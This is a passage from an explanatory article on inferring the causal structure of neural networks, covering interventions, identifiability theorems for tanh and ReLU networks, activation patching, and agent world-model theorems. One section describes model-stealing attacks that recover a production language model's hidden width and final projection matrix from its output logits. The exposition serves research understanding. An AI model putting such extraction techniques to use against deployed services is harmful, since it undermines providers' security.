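# Inferring the causal structure inside a neural network from its behaviour when internal variables are hidden

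## What it means to infer causes inside a network, and what can be hidden

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, and training adjusts the weights, the constants that determine how strongly each number depends on earlier ones. Because nobody writes the rules that connect these numbers, the finished network is hard to understand even though every weight can be inspected. Inferring its causal structure means working out which internal variables affect which others, and through which of them the input affects the output.

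This question draws on two research fields. Causal inference, which developed in statistics and computer science, studies when data on several variables can establish that one affects another. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field within AI research, tries to explain what a network does from its internal computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with behavioural interpretability, which treats the network as a black box and works only with its inputs and outputs.

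A customer using a language model over the internet sees the text it returns and perhaps some probabilities, while the company that trained the model can read and overwrite any number in it. How much either can infer about its causal structure depends on what they can observe, what they can change and what they are willing to assume.

### A network with five variables

Take a network with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each either 0 or 1, two internal units, H₁ and H₂, and one output, Y. Its rules are:

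H₁ = max(0, X₁ + X₂)

H₂ = max(0, X₁ + X₂ − 1)

Y = H₁ − 2H₂

Real networks commonly use the function max(0, ·), which turns negative numbers into zero. Four input combinations are possible, and the network outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

| X₁ | X₂ | H₁ | H₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Together with the inputs, the three equations form a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each computed by a fixed rule from its direct causes and any noise. X₁ and X₂ are exogenous, meaning they come from outside the system, while H₁, H₂ and Y are endogenous, meaning the rules compute them. The causal graph has an arrow from every direct cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from each input to both internal units and from each internal unit to Y, but not between H₁ and H₂.

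An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. To set H₂ to 0, we replace its equation with H₂ = 0, which is written do(H₂ = 0). On the input (1, 1), H₁ is still 2, so the output becomes 2 instead of 0.

Real networks fit this description exactly. A heading in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reads "the compute graph is the causal graph". The input supplies the exogenous variables, the layers supply the rules, and the endogenous variables are the outputs and the activations (the values that internal units take in a given run). Overwriting an activation and letting the rest of the network run forward is an intervention in the strict sense. An ordinary forward pass, meaning one run from input to output, has no noise. As Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a fixed input and a fixed intervention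 determine every activation and the output, so chance enters only through the choice of inputs and interventions. A language model that picks its next word at random does so after the forward pass has produced the probabilities. For networks with random steps inside them, such as the diffusion models that generate images, McGrath and colleagues add the noise as further exogenous variables.

They also warn that although a network *is* a causal model of its own computation, it does not necessarily *contain* a causal model of the world it learned from.

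Someone with access to the network also seldom gains much from learning only which variables affect which. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, and so only reproduce the architecture. Researchers want to know which of these links matter for a given behaviour (the outputs a network gives to chosen inputs) and what the variables along the way represent.

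### Three levels of causal question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels and gives examples of each: association (what a symptom indicates about a disease), intervention (whether aspirin will cure a headache) and counterfactual (whether it was the aspirin that cured it). Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) named the scheme after him in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The small network allows an exact answer at each level if its four inputs occur equally often.

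Association describes what an observer can learn about the output Y from seeing H₂. Y is always 0 when H₂ is 1 and averages 2/3 when H₂ is 0, so an observer who sees a 1 instead of a 0 should expect an output 2/3 lower.

Suppose an intervention sets H₂ to 1 whatever the input. The output is then H₁ − 2, and since H₁ averages 1, the output averages −1. With H₂ set to 0, the output averages 1. Setting H₂ to 1 rather than 0 therefore lowers the average output by 2, three times the drop seen in the association. The two figures differ because the inputs are a confounder, a common cause of H₂ and Y. Whenever the inputs switch H₂ on, they also raise H₁, which raises the output.

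A counterfactual question concerns one particular run. If H₂ was 1 and the output was 0, what would the output have been had H₂ been 0? *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) gives the usual method, which is to infer the exogenous values from the observation and then intervene. Only the input (1, 1) fits the observation. H₁ is 2 on that input, so the output would have been 2, whereas the average output under the same intervention was 1.

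Pearl's central claim about the levels is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Observations alone, however many, do not reveal the effect of an intervention. Assumptions can partly replace the missing information. An investigator who knows the causal graph and has recorded the common cause can sometimes calculate the effect without intervening, by comparing cases with the same value of the common cause and then averaging over its values.

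Pearl treats counterfactuals as a step beyond interventions for a practical reason, which is that nobody can take patients who had a drug and rerun the experiment on them without it. In a neural network, anyone with access to the units can run the same input twice and change one activation the second time. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, nevertheless regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their running example is refusal. A researcher may find that some activations predict whether a model refuses a request (association), or that overwriting them changes how often it refuses (intervention). The researcher may also ask, about one harmful request the model complied with, which change would have made it refuse (counterfactual).

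The disagreement with Pearl's reasoning is smaller than it seems. A second run shows what changing a given set of numbers does on a given input, but not whether those numbers are the model's representation of harm or any other named concept. Most counterfactual claims about language models are claims about such representations.

### When several answers fit

A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that fits the available data and the stated assumptions. The models that the available data cannot tell apart form an equivalence class. Consider a rival to the network above, with the same layout and other weights:

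H₁ = max(0, X₁ − X₂)

H₂ = max(0, X₂ − X₁)

Y = H₁ + H₂

The rival network gives the same outputs as the original on all four inputs, but the two have little in common inside. On the input (0, 1), H₂ is already 0 in the original, so setting it to 0 changes nothing, while in the rival the same change switches the output from 1 to 0. The effect of H₂ is therefore not identifiable from the behaviour on these four inputs alone.

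More data can distinguish the original from the rival. If the investigator may also feed in the number 2, the input (2, 0) produces 0 from the original and 2 from the rival. Assuming that no input has a negative weight would also exclude the rival, but unlike the result of the extra input, this assumption is not evidence and is only as reliable as the reasons for believing it.

Equivalence classes of explanations can also arise when the network itself is fully known. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with one input X, which is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B that each copy X, and an output that is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation here is a set of internal nodes claimed to produce the output, and it passes the test if the output stays the same when all other internal nodes are held at 0. The sets {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass. Preferring the smallest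 explanation rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B}. Because A and B play identical roles in the network, no preference that treats them alike can choose between them.

Intervening on single nodes can distinguish these explanations. When X is 0, setting A to 1 makes the real network output 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A, leaving the one that mentions both. As the paper notes, adding such queries can shrink an equivalence class but never enlarge it. If more than one member remains, the right thing to report is the whole class. It is obvious which interventions to try in this example, but choosing them in a large network is an open problem.

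### Three ways of being hidden

A variable is hidden in the causal sense if it takes part in the computation but nobody has recorded it. Engineers also call units such as H₁ and H₂ hidden because they lie between input and output, but many of these units are recorded and so are not hidden in the causal sense.

Sometimes the investigator sees only outputs. A paying customer, for example, chooses inputs and reads what comes back but sees neither H₁ nor H₂. The customer's only causal intervention is to choose the input, which affects the internal variables only through the rules that the customer is trying to discover.

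Sometimes the investigator has recorded only some of the units. An observer with records of H₂ and Y, but not of H₁ or the inputs, will calculate the drop of 2/3 and cannot tell from those records that setting H₂ would lower the output by 2. Researchers can also choose to be in this position, when they record only one layer of a large model.

Sometimes every unit is recorded, but the variables that matter are unknown combinations of units. In the small network, neither unit represents the fact that at least one input is 1. The difference H₁ − H₂ represents it exactly, since it is 0 on the input (0, 0) and 1 on the other three. H₂ by itself represents the fact that both inputs are 1. We can therefore describe the network as computing "at least one" and "both" and subtracting the second from the first, and this description is as accurate as the original equations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic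 Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states that, in general, a suitable change of coordinates yields another causal model equally faithful to the network. At the extreme, any black box counts as a causal model with a single internal variable, its output.

The effect of an intervention depends on which variables are chosen. On the input (1, 1), setting the unit H₂ to 0 and leaving H₁ alone produces an output of 2, which the intact network doesn't give for any of its four inputs. Setting the variable "both" to 0 while holding "at least one" at 1 changes H₁ from 2 to 1 and H₂ from 1 to 0. The output is then 1, which is correct for an input with exactly one 1.

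Having the weights solves the problems of seeing only outputs and of missing records, because anyone who has them can run the network, read every unit and overwrite any of them. The problem of unknown variables remains. McGrath and colleagues describe this situation as almost the reverse of ordinary causal analysis. The causal model is known with certainty and experiments are quick, but there are enormously many parameters, they have no obvious meaning, and the right unit of analysis is unclear. A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab calls it something of a paradox that one can walk through every operation of a network and still be unable to say whether it treats all groups of people fairly.

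### Features, circuits and patching

A feature is a direction or subspace of a network's activations treated as one variable, and researchers usually find it with a learned method. H₁ − H₂ is a feature of the small network. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace as a feature and leave its meaning to further evidence, while Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that predict a concept and are causally relevant to it. The geometric usage is safer because calling something a feature then doesn't claim that it meets either of those conditions. Researchers look beyond single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A leading hypothesis is that this happens because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

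A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder φ turns the activation vector a into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, and a decoder ψ multiplies each coefficient by its direction and adds up the results. In the version that Joshi and colleagues write out, training minimises the average of

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

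where the left-hand term is the error of reconstruction and the right-hand term, weighted by λ, penalises large coefficients and so favours lists with few entries. The formula contains nothing about what any direction means or causes. Labels come afterwards, for instance from a description of the texts on which a coefficient is high.

A circuit is a part of the network claimed to produce a given behaviour. Formally, it is a piece of the computation graph, whose nodes may be whole layers, smaller components or features. To test a proposed circuit, researchers commonly disable everything outside it and check whether the behaviour persists, as in the example with nodes A and B.

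Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with a value from another run, or with a fixed value, and measures the change in output. In a typical design the researcher runs the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version of it, then repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean run. Asiaee writes the usual score as

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

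with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. In the small network, let (1, 0) be the clean input, with output 1, and (1, 1) the corrupted one, with output 0. Copying H₂ alone produces the output 2. The ratio is 2, and the score reports full recovery although the output is wrong. Copying the feature "both" in the way described above produces exactly 1.

An interchange intervention is activation patching used to test whether an internal value plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm. The Stanford tutorial illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a sum S, then adds the third. On the input (1, 3, 5), the algorithm has S = 4 and answers 9; on (4, 5, 6), it has S = 9 and answers 15. Replacing the first S with the second should change the first answer to 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher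 picks an internal unit that may correspond to S, copies its activation from the network's run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 3, 5), and looks at the output. An answer of 14 is one piece of evidence that the unit plays the role of S, and agreement on all inputs would establish it. The proportion of such tests that match the algorithm's prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The same test works on features. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace of an activation vector where swaps between runs produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The variable being tested is therefore one that training selected for passing the test.

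## Theorems on what inputs and outputs alone determine

Two programs each take three numbers, x, y and z, and return one. The first adds y and z and multiplies the sum by x. The second multiplies x by y and x by z and adds the products. An observer who can try any input but sees only the result can never tell the programs apart, because x(y + z) always equals xy + xz. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to show what such an observer misses. The programs can respond differently if someone changes x only on the connection that feeds the first multiplication. With x = 2 and y = z = 1, both programs return 4. When the value on that connection becomes 3, the first program returns 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 and the second returns 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5.

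Inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish two neural networks that compute the same function, so the networks belong to one equivalence class however much their internal rules differ. To infer anything about the interior, an outside observer therefore has to assume something about the kind of network it is. The usual assumption is that the architecture is known, meaning the number of layers, the number of units in each, the connections between them and the function that each unit applies. The weights and biases remain unknown (a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs). Anyone who worked them out would know every rule of the structural causal model and could calculate the effect of any intervention.

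In the theorems below on tanh and ReLU networks, the observer can feed in any real numbers and read the outputs exactly, but does not change anything inside the network.

### Tanh networks

Much of the theory concerns units that apply tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Two kinds of change to a tanh network leave its function unchanged. One is swapping units within a layer, along with their weights and biases. The other is flipping the sign of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together, which works because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). A layer of n units therefore has n! × 2ⁿ equivalent settings, or 8 for two units and about 3.7 billion for ten.

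It is easy to check that these changes preserve the function. The hard part, as *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) points out, is proving that no other change does. Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer and no superfluous units. His key lemma, restated in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020), concerns sums of stretched and shifted tanh curves. Such a sum can be constant in only two basic ways, when a curve cancels either an identical copy of itself or its mirror image.

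Allowing complex inputs shows why. On real inputs tanh stays between −1 and 1, but on complex inputs it goes to infinity at isolated points called poles. Suppose a unit with one input contributes 3·tanh(2x + 1) to the output. Its poles are spaced π/2 apart on the vertical line in the complex plane with real part −1/2. The position of the line gives the ratio of bias to incoming weight, and the spacing gives the size of the incoming weight. The strength of each pole, here 3/2, gives the ratio of outgoing to incoming weight. Only two settings of incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight match all three values, namely (2, 1, 3) and (−2, −1, −3), and they differ by the sign change described above.

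When several units have poles on the same line, the unit with the largest incoming weight has the pole closest to the real axis, unless another unit duplicates it up to sign. One could identify that unit, subtract it and repeat the process with the rest. Real inputs are enough for this, because a tanh network's values on real inputs determine its values on complex ones.

Fefferman extended the result to any number of layers in *Reconstructing a Neural Net from Its Output* (1994). Near a pole of a first-layer unit, the input to the second-layer units goes to infinity and passes infinitely many of their poles, so the second layer's poles cluster around those of the first. Fefferman showed that the arrangement of these poles determines the number of layers and units, the weights, and the biases.

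Fefferman's theorem requires every unit to connect to every unit in the next layer. No bias may be zero, and no two units in a layer may have the same bias. The ratio of the weights from one unit to any two units in the next layer must not be a fraction with a denominator of 100D² or less, where D is the number of units in that next layer. For a layer of ten units, this excludes all fractions with denominators up to 10,000. Fefferman needed these conditions for his proof. They don't mark the cases where uniqueness fails, and he suggested looking for weaker ones.

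Vlačić and Bölcskei showed that two networks whose hidden units all apply tanh must have the same layout if they compute the same function and meet two conditions. Every hidden unit must have a path to the output, and no two units with the same inputs may have incoming weights and biases that are identical or differ only by a common sign. The layout is otherwise free, and connections may skip layers. An observer can therefore discover the architecture of such a network instead of assuming it.

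These results assume that the output is known for every possible input. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) shows that, for a fixed architecture with P weights and biases, almost any 2P + 1 inputs are enough. The number comes from counting dimensions. It takes 2P numbers to describe a pair of networks. Among the pairs that compute different functions, those that agree on one typical input form a set with at least one dimension fewer, and every further input removes another. After 2P + 1 inputs, no such pair is left. A tanh network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine weights and biases, so its outputs on almost any nineteen inputs determine all of them up to reordering and sign.

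The theorem assumes exact outputs, which computers cannot produce. Grohs and Trödler prove that small errors in the outputs cause at most proportional errors in the reconstructed function, but the constant of proportionality can be very large. They also show that two standard fitting methods converge to the right weights, but only if they start close to them. In earlier work, they found a harsher limit for rounded outputs. The worst-case root-mean-square error of any method shrinks no faster than 1/√m, where m is the number of outputs, until m reaches a threshold that can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

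### ReLU networks

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes the function max(0, ·). The five-variable network from the previous section has two ReLUs, H₁ = max(0, X₁ + X₂) and H₂ = max(0, X₁ + X₂ − 1), and its output is Y = H₁ − 2H₂. A rival with quite different internal rules gave identical outputs on the four binary inputs. Real-valued inputs provide more information. If s = X₁ + X₂, the output is 0 while s is negative, rises with slope 1 until s = 1 and then falls with slope −1.

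An observer who knows that the network has one layer of two ReLU units can infer that one unit switches on or off at each kink, s = 0 and s = 1. Since the output is flat for negative s, both units must be off there. The slope changes by 1 at the first kink and by −2 at the second, and each change equals a unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. The observer can't determine the two weights separately, because max(0, cx) = c·max(0, x) for any positive c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weight and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. This scaling replaces the sign change of tanh units, and reordering the units still leaves the output unchanged.

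Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turn this idea into a theorem for networks of any depth. A unit's boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches on or off. With two inputs, the boundary of a first-layer unit is a straight line, whose equation gives the unit's weights and bias up to a factor. The boundary of a deeper unit bends where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, because the earlier unit starts or stops contributing there. The bend therefore shows which of the two units is in the later layer, and its sharpness gives the weight between them.

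The outputs determine the architecture and all hidden weights and biases, up to reordering and scaling, under three conditions. Every switch must leave a visible kink in the function, the boundaries of any two connected units must cross somewhere, and the network must not belong to a set of exceptions with zero volume.

Rolnick and Körding also tested an algorithm on small networks, some with random weights and some trained, for instance to recognise handwritten digits. It recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with two to four layers, but sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights in two-layer networks. They note that adding noise to the outputs would defeat the method.

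No fixed list of test inputs can do for ReLU networks what 2P + 1 inputs do for tanh networks. Grohs and Trödler cite a proof of this for networks with a single hidden layer. Three ReLU units can produce a narrow bump that is zero elsewhere and fits between any inputs chosen in advance. A tanh network cannot produce such a bump, because its values on any small region determine its values everywhere. With ReLU networks, the observer has to choose later inputs based on earlier outputs.

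### Which internal effects survive the symmetries

Some questions about interventions have definite answers even if the weights are known only up to scaling, but others do not. For example, a network with h = 2x and y = 3h returns y = 6x, and so does one with h = 6x and y = h. These could be ReLU networks when x is positive, because a ReLU unit passes positive input on unchanged. The table gives each network's output under intervention when x = 1, for which both return 6 without intervention.

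| Intervention on h | h = 2x, y = 3h | h = 6x, y = h |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to h | 9 | 7 |
| Set h to 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Set h to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double h | 12 | 12 |
| Copy h from a run with x = 5 | 30 | 30 |

Adding 1 to h raises the output by 3 in one network and by 1 in the other, so behaviour alone cannot determine the effect of adding 1. Copying h from another run gives the same output in both, because the copied value is in each network's own units. Setting h to zero or doubling it also gives the same output in both, because neither operation depends on the unit of measurement. An intervention is undetermined if its effect depends on a number that the investigator chose on an absolute scale.

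In this chain, copying h only reproduces the output for x = 5, which the observer could get by running the network on that input. Copying a hidden value becomes informative when the input has a second route to the output. In the network with five variables, copying H₂ from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1) gives the output 2, and so does every rescaled version of that network. An outside observer who knows the architecture, and whose network meets the conditions of the theorems, could therefore predict the result of an activation patching experiment without seeing the hidden variables. This is possible mainly because the architecture is assumed to be known.

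Sign changes in tanh networks work much the same way. Adding a fixed amount to a unit may raise the output in one version and lower it in another, while zeroing the unit or copying its value has the same effect in both. Reordering changes a unit's position in the list, so the observer can make predictions about "the unit that switches at s = 1" but not about "unit 2". Scaling changes individual weights, but in a ReLU network it preserves the product of the weights along a path from input to output, because each factor of c on a unit's incoming weight cancels with the 1/c on its outgoing weight.

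Orujlu and colleagues describe a broader version of this freedom, for the signals that one variable passes to another. Any reversible recoding of a signal has no observable effect if the receiving rule undoes it. They call the choice of coding a "gauge", a term from physics. They advise reporting only quantities that don't depend on this choice, unless convention fixes one coding or a physical channel singles one out. However, no recoding of this kind connects x(y + z) with xy + xz. The two programs send x along different numbers of connections, and the results 6 and 5 differ in any units.

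### What the output probabilities of language models reveal

None of these theorems covers a commercial language model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list the obstacles to using methods developed for ReLU networks on such models. The inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an observer cannot vary them by small amounts. The models use other activation functions and contain components, such as attention, that the methods cannot handle. They are also orders of magnitude larger than any network anyone has applied the methods to, and their outputs have limited precision.

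The last step of such a model is simple, though. The model multiplies its final hidden vector, a list of h numbers computed from the prompt, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The LLaMA models that Carlini and colleagues mention have h between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so their 32,000 logits can vary in at most h independent directions.

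Counting those directions therefore gives h, the width of the model, as long as the prompts are varied enough to make the hidden vector use all of its dimensions. On six open models of known width, the count was almost exactly right for five. It gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose official width is 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. Carlini and colleagues also confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for the older OpenAI models ada and babbage, and found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

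The same outputs also determine W up to a linear map. If G is any invertible h × h matrix, a model with final matrix WG and hidden vector G⁻¹g has the same logits as one with W and g. This extends the scaling example, which has one free factor per unit in a ReLU layer, to h² free numbers that can mix all the units together. Carlini and colleagues prove that for transformers with residual connections, in which each layer adds its result to a running total, no method can recover W exactly from the logits. They also show that the unknown part can in principle be reduced to a rotation or reflection, which has about half as many free numbers, but they have no efficient way to do this.

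This reveals only a little about the network's causal structure. The final hidden vector is a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another, and all of the prompt's influence on the next token passes through it. An observer can determine the mediator's width from the probabilities, but not the effect of zeroing or copying one of its coordinates, because a different G gives different coordinates. Copying the whole vector from another prompt only produces that prompt's probabilities.

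In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) look for structure in longer stretches of text. They build a table with one row for each opening text and columns holding the next-token logits after various continuations of that text. In a wide range of open models, combinations of relatively few rows approximate all the others, a property they call approximately low logit rank. This property doesn't follow from the narrowness of the final layer, which constrains only one token at a time, and it was absent at the start of training.

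If the property held exactly, a model with a very different internal structure would assign the same probability to every text. This equivalent model keeps a list of d numbers, where d is the rank. For each new token, it multiplies the list by a matrix specific to that token and its position, and it uses another matrix to turn the list into logits. It has no attention, and its only nonlinear step is converting the logits into probabilities. Golowich and colleagues prove that the models with exact logit rank d or less are precisely those with an equivalent of this kind. One could intervene on the attention components of a transformer in this class, but its equivalent would have no corresponding components.

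The follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any model of approximately low logit rank if it can query the logits after texts of its choice. Choosing the texts matters because even models of rank 2 can encode a problem that most experts consider intractable from random samples alone. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) had proved a similar result for models whose output probabilities, rather than logits, have low rank.

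The theorem does not yet apply to real models. It requires the approximation error to fall like a large power of 1/d as the permitted rank d rises. In the paper's measurements on OLMo2-1b, an open model, the error fell like 1/d^0.1, so halving it would take a rank about a thousand times higher. Even where the theorem applies, the algorithm learns only the distribution of outputs. It produces another member of the equivalence class and does not reveal the original model's internal variables.

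### Redundant units and unknown architectures

The positive theorems all exclude networks with redundant parts. Grohs and Trödler identify three ways in which a tanh unit can be redundant. Its incoming weights may all be zero, in which case its output is constant and the next layer's biases can absorb it. Its outgoing weights may all be zero, in which case it has no effect on the network's output. Or it may duplicate another unit up to sign. Suppose that H and H′ are duplicates and y = aH + bH′ with a + b = 3. The outputs are the same for a = 3 and b = 0, for a = b = 1.5, and for a = 5 and b = −2, but zeroing H alone lowers y by 3H, 1.5H or 5H respectively. Inputs and outputs therefore determine the pair's joint effect but not how it is divided between the two units.

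Weight settings with redundant tanh units have zero volume in the space of all settings, so a network with randomly drawn weights almost certainly has no redundant units. Trained weights are not random draws, however, and the theorems don't rule out training that ends at or near such a setting. Even weights that are only near one are hard to recover from inputs and outputs. If two units are almost duplicates, large opposite changes to their outgoing weights barely alter the output, and ordinary rounding hides the difference.

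In ReLU networks, the exceptions occupy a nonzero volume of parameter space. Rolnick and Körding give the example of two connected units that are never active on the same input. The weight between them has no effect on the output, and this remains true if any of the weights involved changes slightly. Such a pair does not meet the second condition of their theorem, which requires the boundaries of connected units to cross. Their algorithm can still recover the weights between units whose boundaries do cross.

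An unknown architecture causes a different problem, since variables can then appear and disappear. Vlačić and Bölcskei show this with the clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), which satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1)

for every t. Two units can therefore stand in for one, and since each of the two can be split again, infinitely many networks compute the same function. An observer who sees only outputs cannot say whether the original contains one variable or fifty. For the ordinary ReLU, max(0, max(0, t)) = max(0, t), so an extra layer can simply pass a value along. Vlačić and Bölcskei also exhibit ReLU networks that return 0 on every input although none of their units is redundant in the simple ways listed above. Adding such a network to another one gives it new internal parts and leaves its behaviour alone.

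Tanh networks do not have this problem, because the only tanh network that always returns 0 and has no redundant parts is the empty one. But an observer has to know that the units are tanh units. A finite set of outputs cannot establish even the size of the network because, without a known limit on size, a larger network can match every recorded output and differ on the next input. The count of 2P + 1 can be calculated only if P is known.

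## Theorems on what an agent's choices reveal about its model of the world

The theorems on tanh and ReLU networks require the observer to know the architecture, but another group of theorems requires no knowledge of the network's interior. These theorems concern agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. They show that an observer who knows an agent's goal can work out a model of its environment from its choices alone, provided the agent pursues the goal well in many situations. They do not establish whether the network contains variables arranged like that model.

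### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

The central theorem is from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The environment is a set of variables linked by a causal graph. The agent observes some of these variables and makes one decision. A utility function then gives a score that depends on the decision and some of the variables. A policy is the agent's rule for turning what it observes into a decision. The policy's regret is the gap between its average score and the best achievable average.

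The observer considers many changes to the environment, and the agent knows which change has been made but cannot retrain. Each change must be a local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone. Setting a variable to 1, adding 2 to it and swapping 0 with 1 are all local. Making Y depend on X is not allowed, because it would be impossible if Y already caused X, and the observer doesn't yet know the graph. The observer may also hide some of the agent's inputs, or mix interventions by choosing one at random with stated probabilities.

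The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The observer knows the utility function.
- The agent's regret is at most δ under every permitted change.
- The decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the score. Diagnosing a disease satisfies this condition, but moving objects around a room usually doesn't.
- Some change to the environment changes the best decision. Without this, an agent could always make the same choice and reveal nothing.

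If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility, including those the agent never observes. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as when a variable affects the spread of the utility but not its average.

### How a switch between actions reveals a probability

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the proof with a numerical example in which an agent chooses between two treatments.

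Suppose an infection comes in two strains, H = 0 and H = 1, and is either resistant (R = 0) or susceptible (R = 1) to drug A. Strain 1 occurs in 40% of patients. It is susceptible 80% of the time, while strain 0 is susceptible 25% of the time. Drug A scores 1 if the infection is susceptible and 0 otherwise. Drug B always scores 0.5. The agent sees neither H nor R but makes optimal choices. The observer knows the scores but not the percentages or whether the strain affects susceptibility.

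Let p₁ be the chance that the infection is susceptible when an experimenter sets H to 1. To find it, the observer asks what the agent would choose if the experimenter set R to 0 with probability α and otherwise set H to 1. Drug A would then score (1 − α)p₁ on average. The agent chooses A when α is small and switches to B at α = 0.375. The two drugs must be equally good at that point, so

(1 − 0.375)p₁ = 0.5, which gives p₁ = 0.8.

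With H set to 0, the agent chooses B from the start, so the observer mixes in the opposite intervention, R = 1. Drug A then scores α + (1 − α)p₀ on average, where p₀ is the chance that strain 0 is susceptible. The agent switches to A at α = 1/3, which gives p₀ = 0.25.

Setting H changes the probability of R, so H is a cause of R. The experimenter could not have inferred this from the natural frequencies of H and R, which could be the same if R caused H instead. In that case, setting H would leave R at its overall rate of 47%, and the agent would have the same switch point, about 0.06, whether the experimenter set H to 0 or to 1.

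The agent's choice between two drugs in this example reveals how H affects R, even though the score does not depend directly on H. The general proof repeats the procedure for variables further upstream. The AI Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the intuition as an induction from the direct causes of the utility to the causes of those causes, and so on.

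An imperfect agent's choices reveal the probabilities only approximately. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between α = 0.31 and α = 0.44 in the experiment with H = 1. The observer's estimate of p₁ may then be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89, and the estimate of p₀ anywhere from 0.17 to 0.32. These ranges do not overlap, so the observer can still detect the arrow from H to R, but could not detect a weak effect with errors this large. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and that the recovered graph may lack the weakest arrows. They also prove a converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret.

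These theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's exact policy under every intervention. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments the observer would need if each one returned only one action sampled from the policy. The theorems also assume that the agent's decisions don't affect its environment, but this restriction matters less, because *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents whose actions do affect their environment must also have learned its causal model if they can adapt to distribution shifts.

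### Agents with multi-step goals

The observer can also leave the environment as it is and vary the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an environment with a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state and takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on that state and action. These probabilities stay constant over time, and the agent can reach any state from any other.

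A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal of depth up to n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The observer knows which goal the agent is pursuing and sees its actions.

Suppose the observer wants to know the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. Both require the agent to make a fixed number of attempts, each time taking action a in s and returning to s between attempts. One alternative succeeds if s′ follows at most r times, and the other if it follows more than r times. The alternatives require different first actions, so the agent's first move shows which it is pursuing. If P is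 0.3 and there are 20 attempts, the alternatives have the following chances of success.

| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.76 | more than r |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | more than r |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.39 | at most r |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.23 | at most r |

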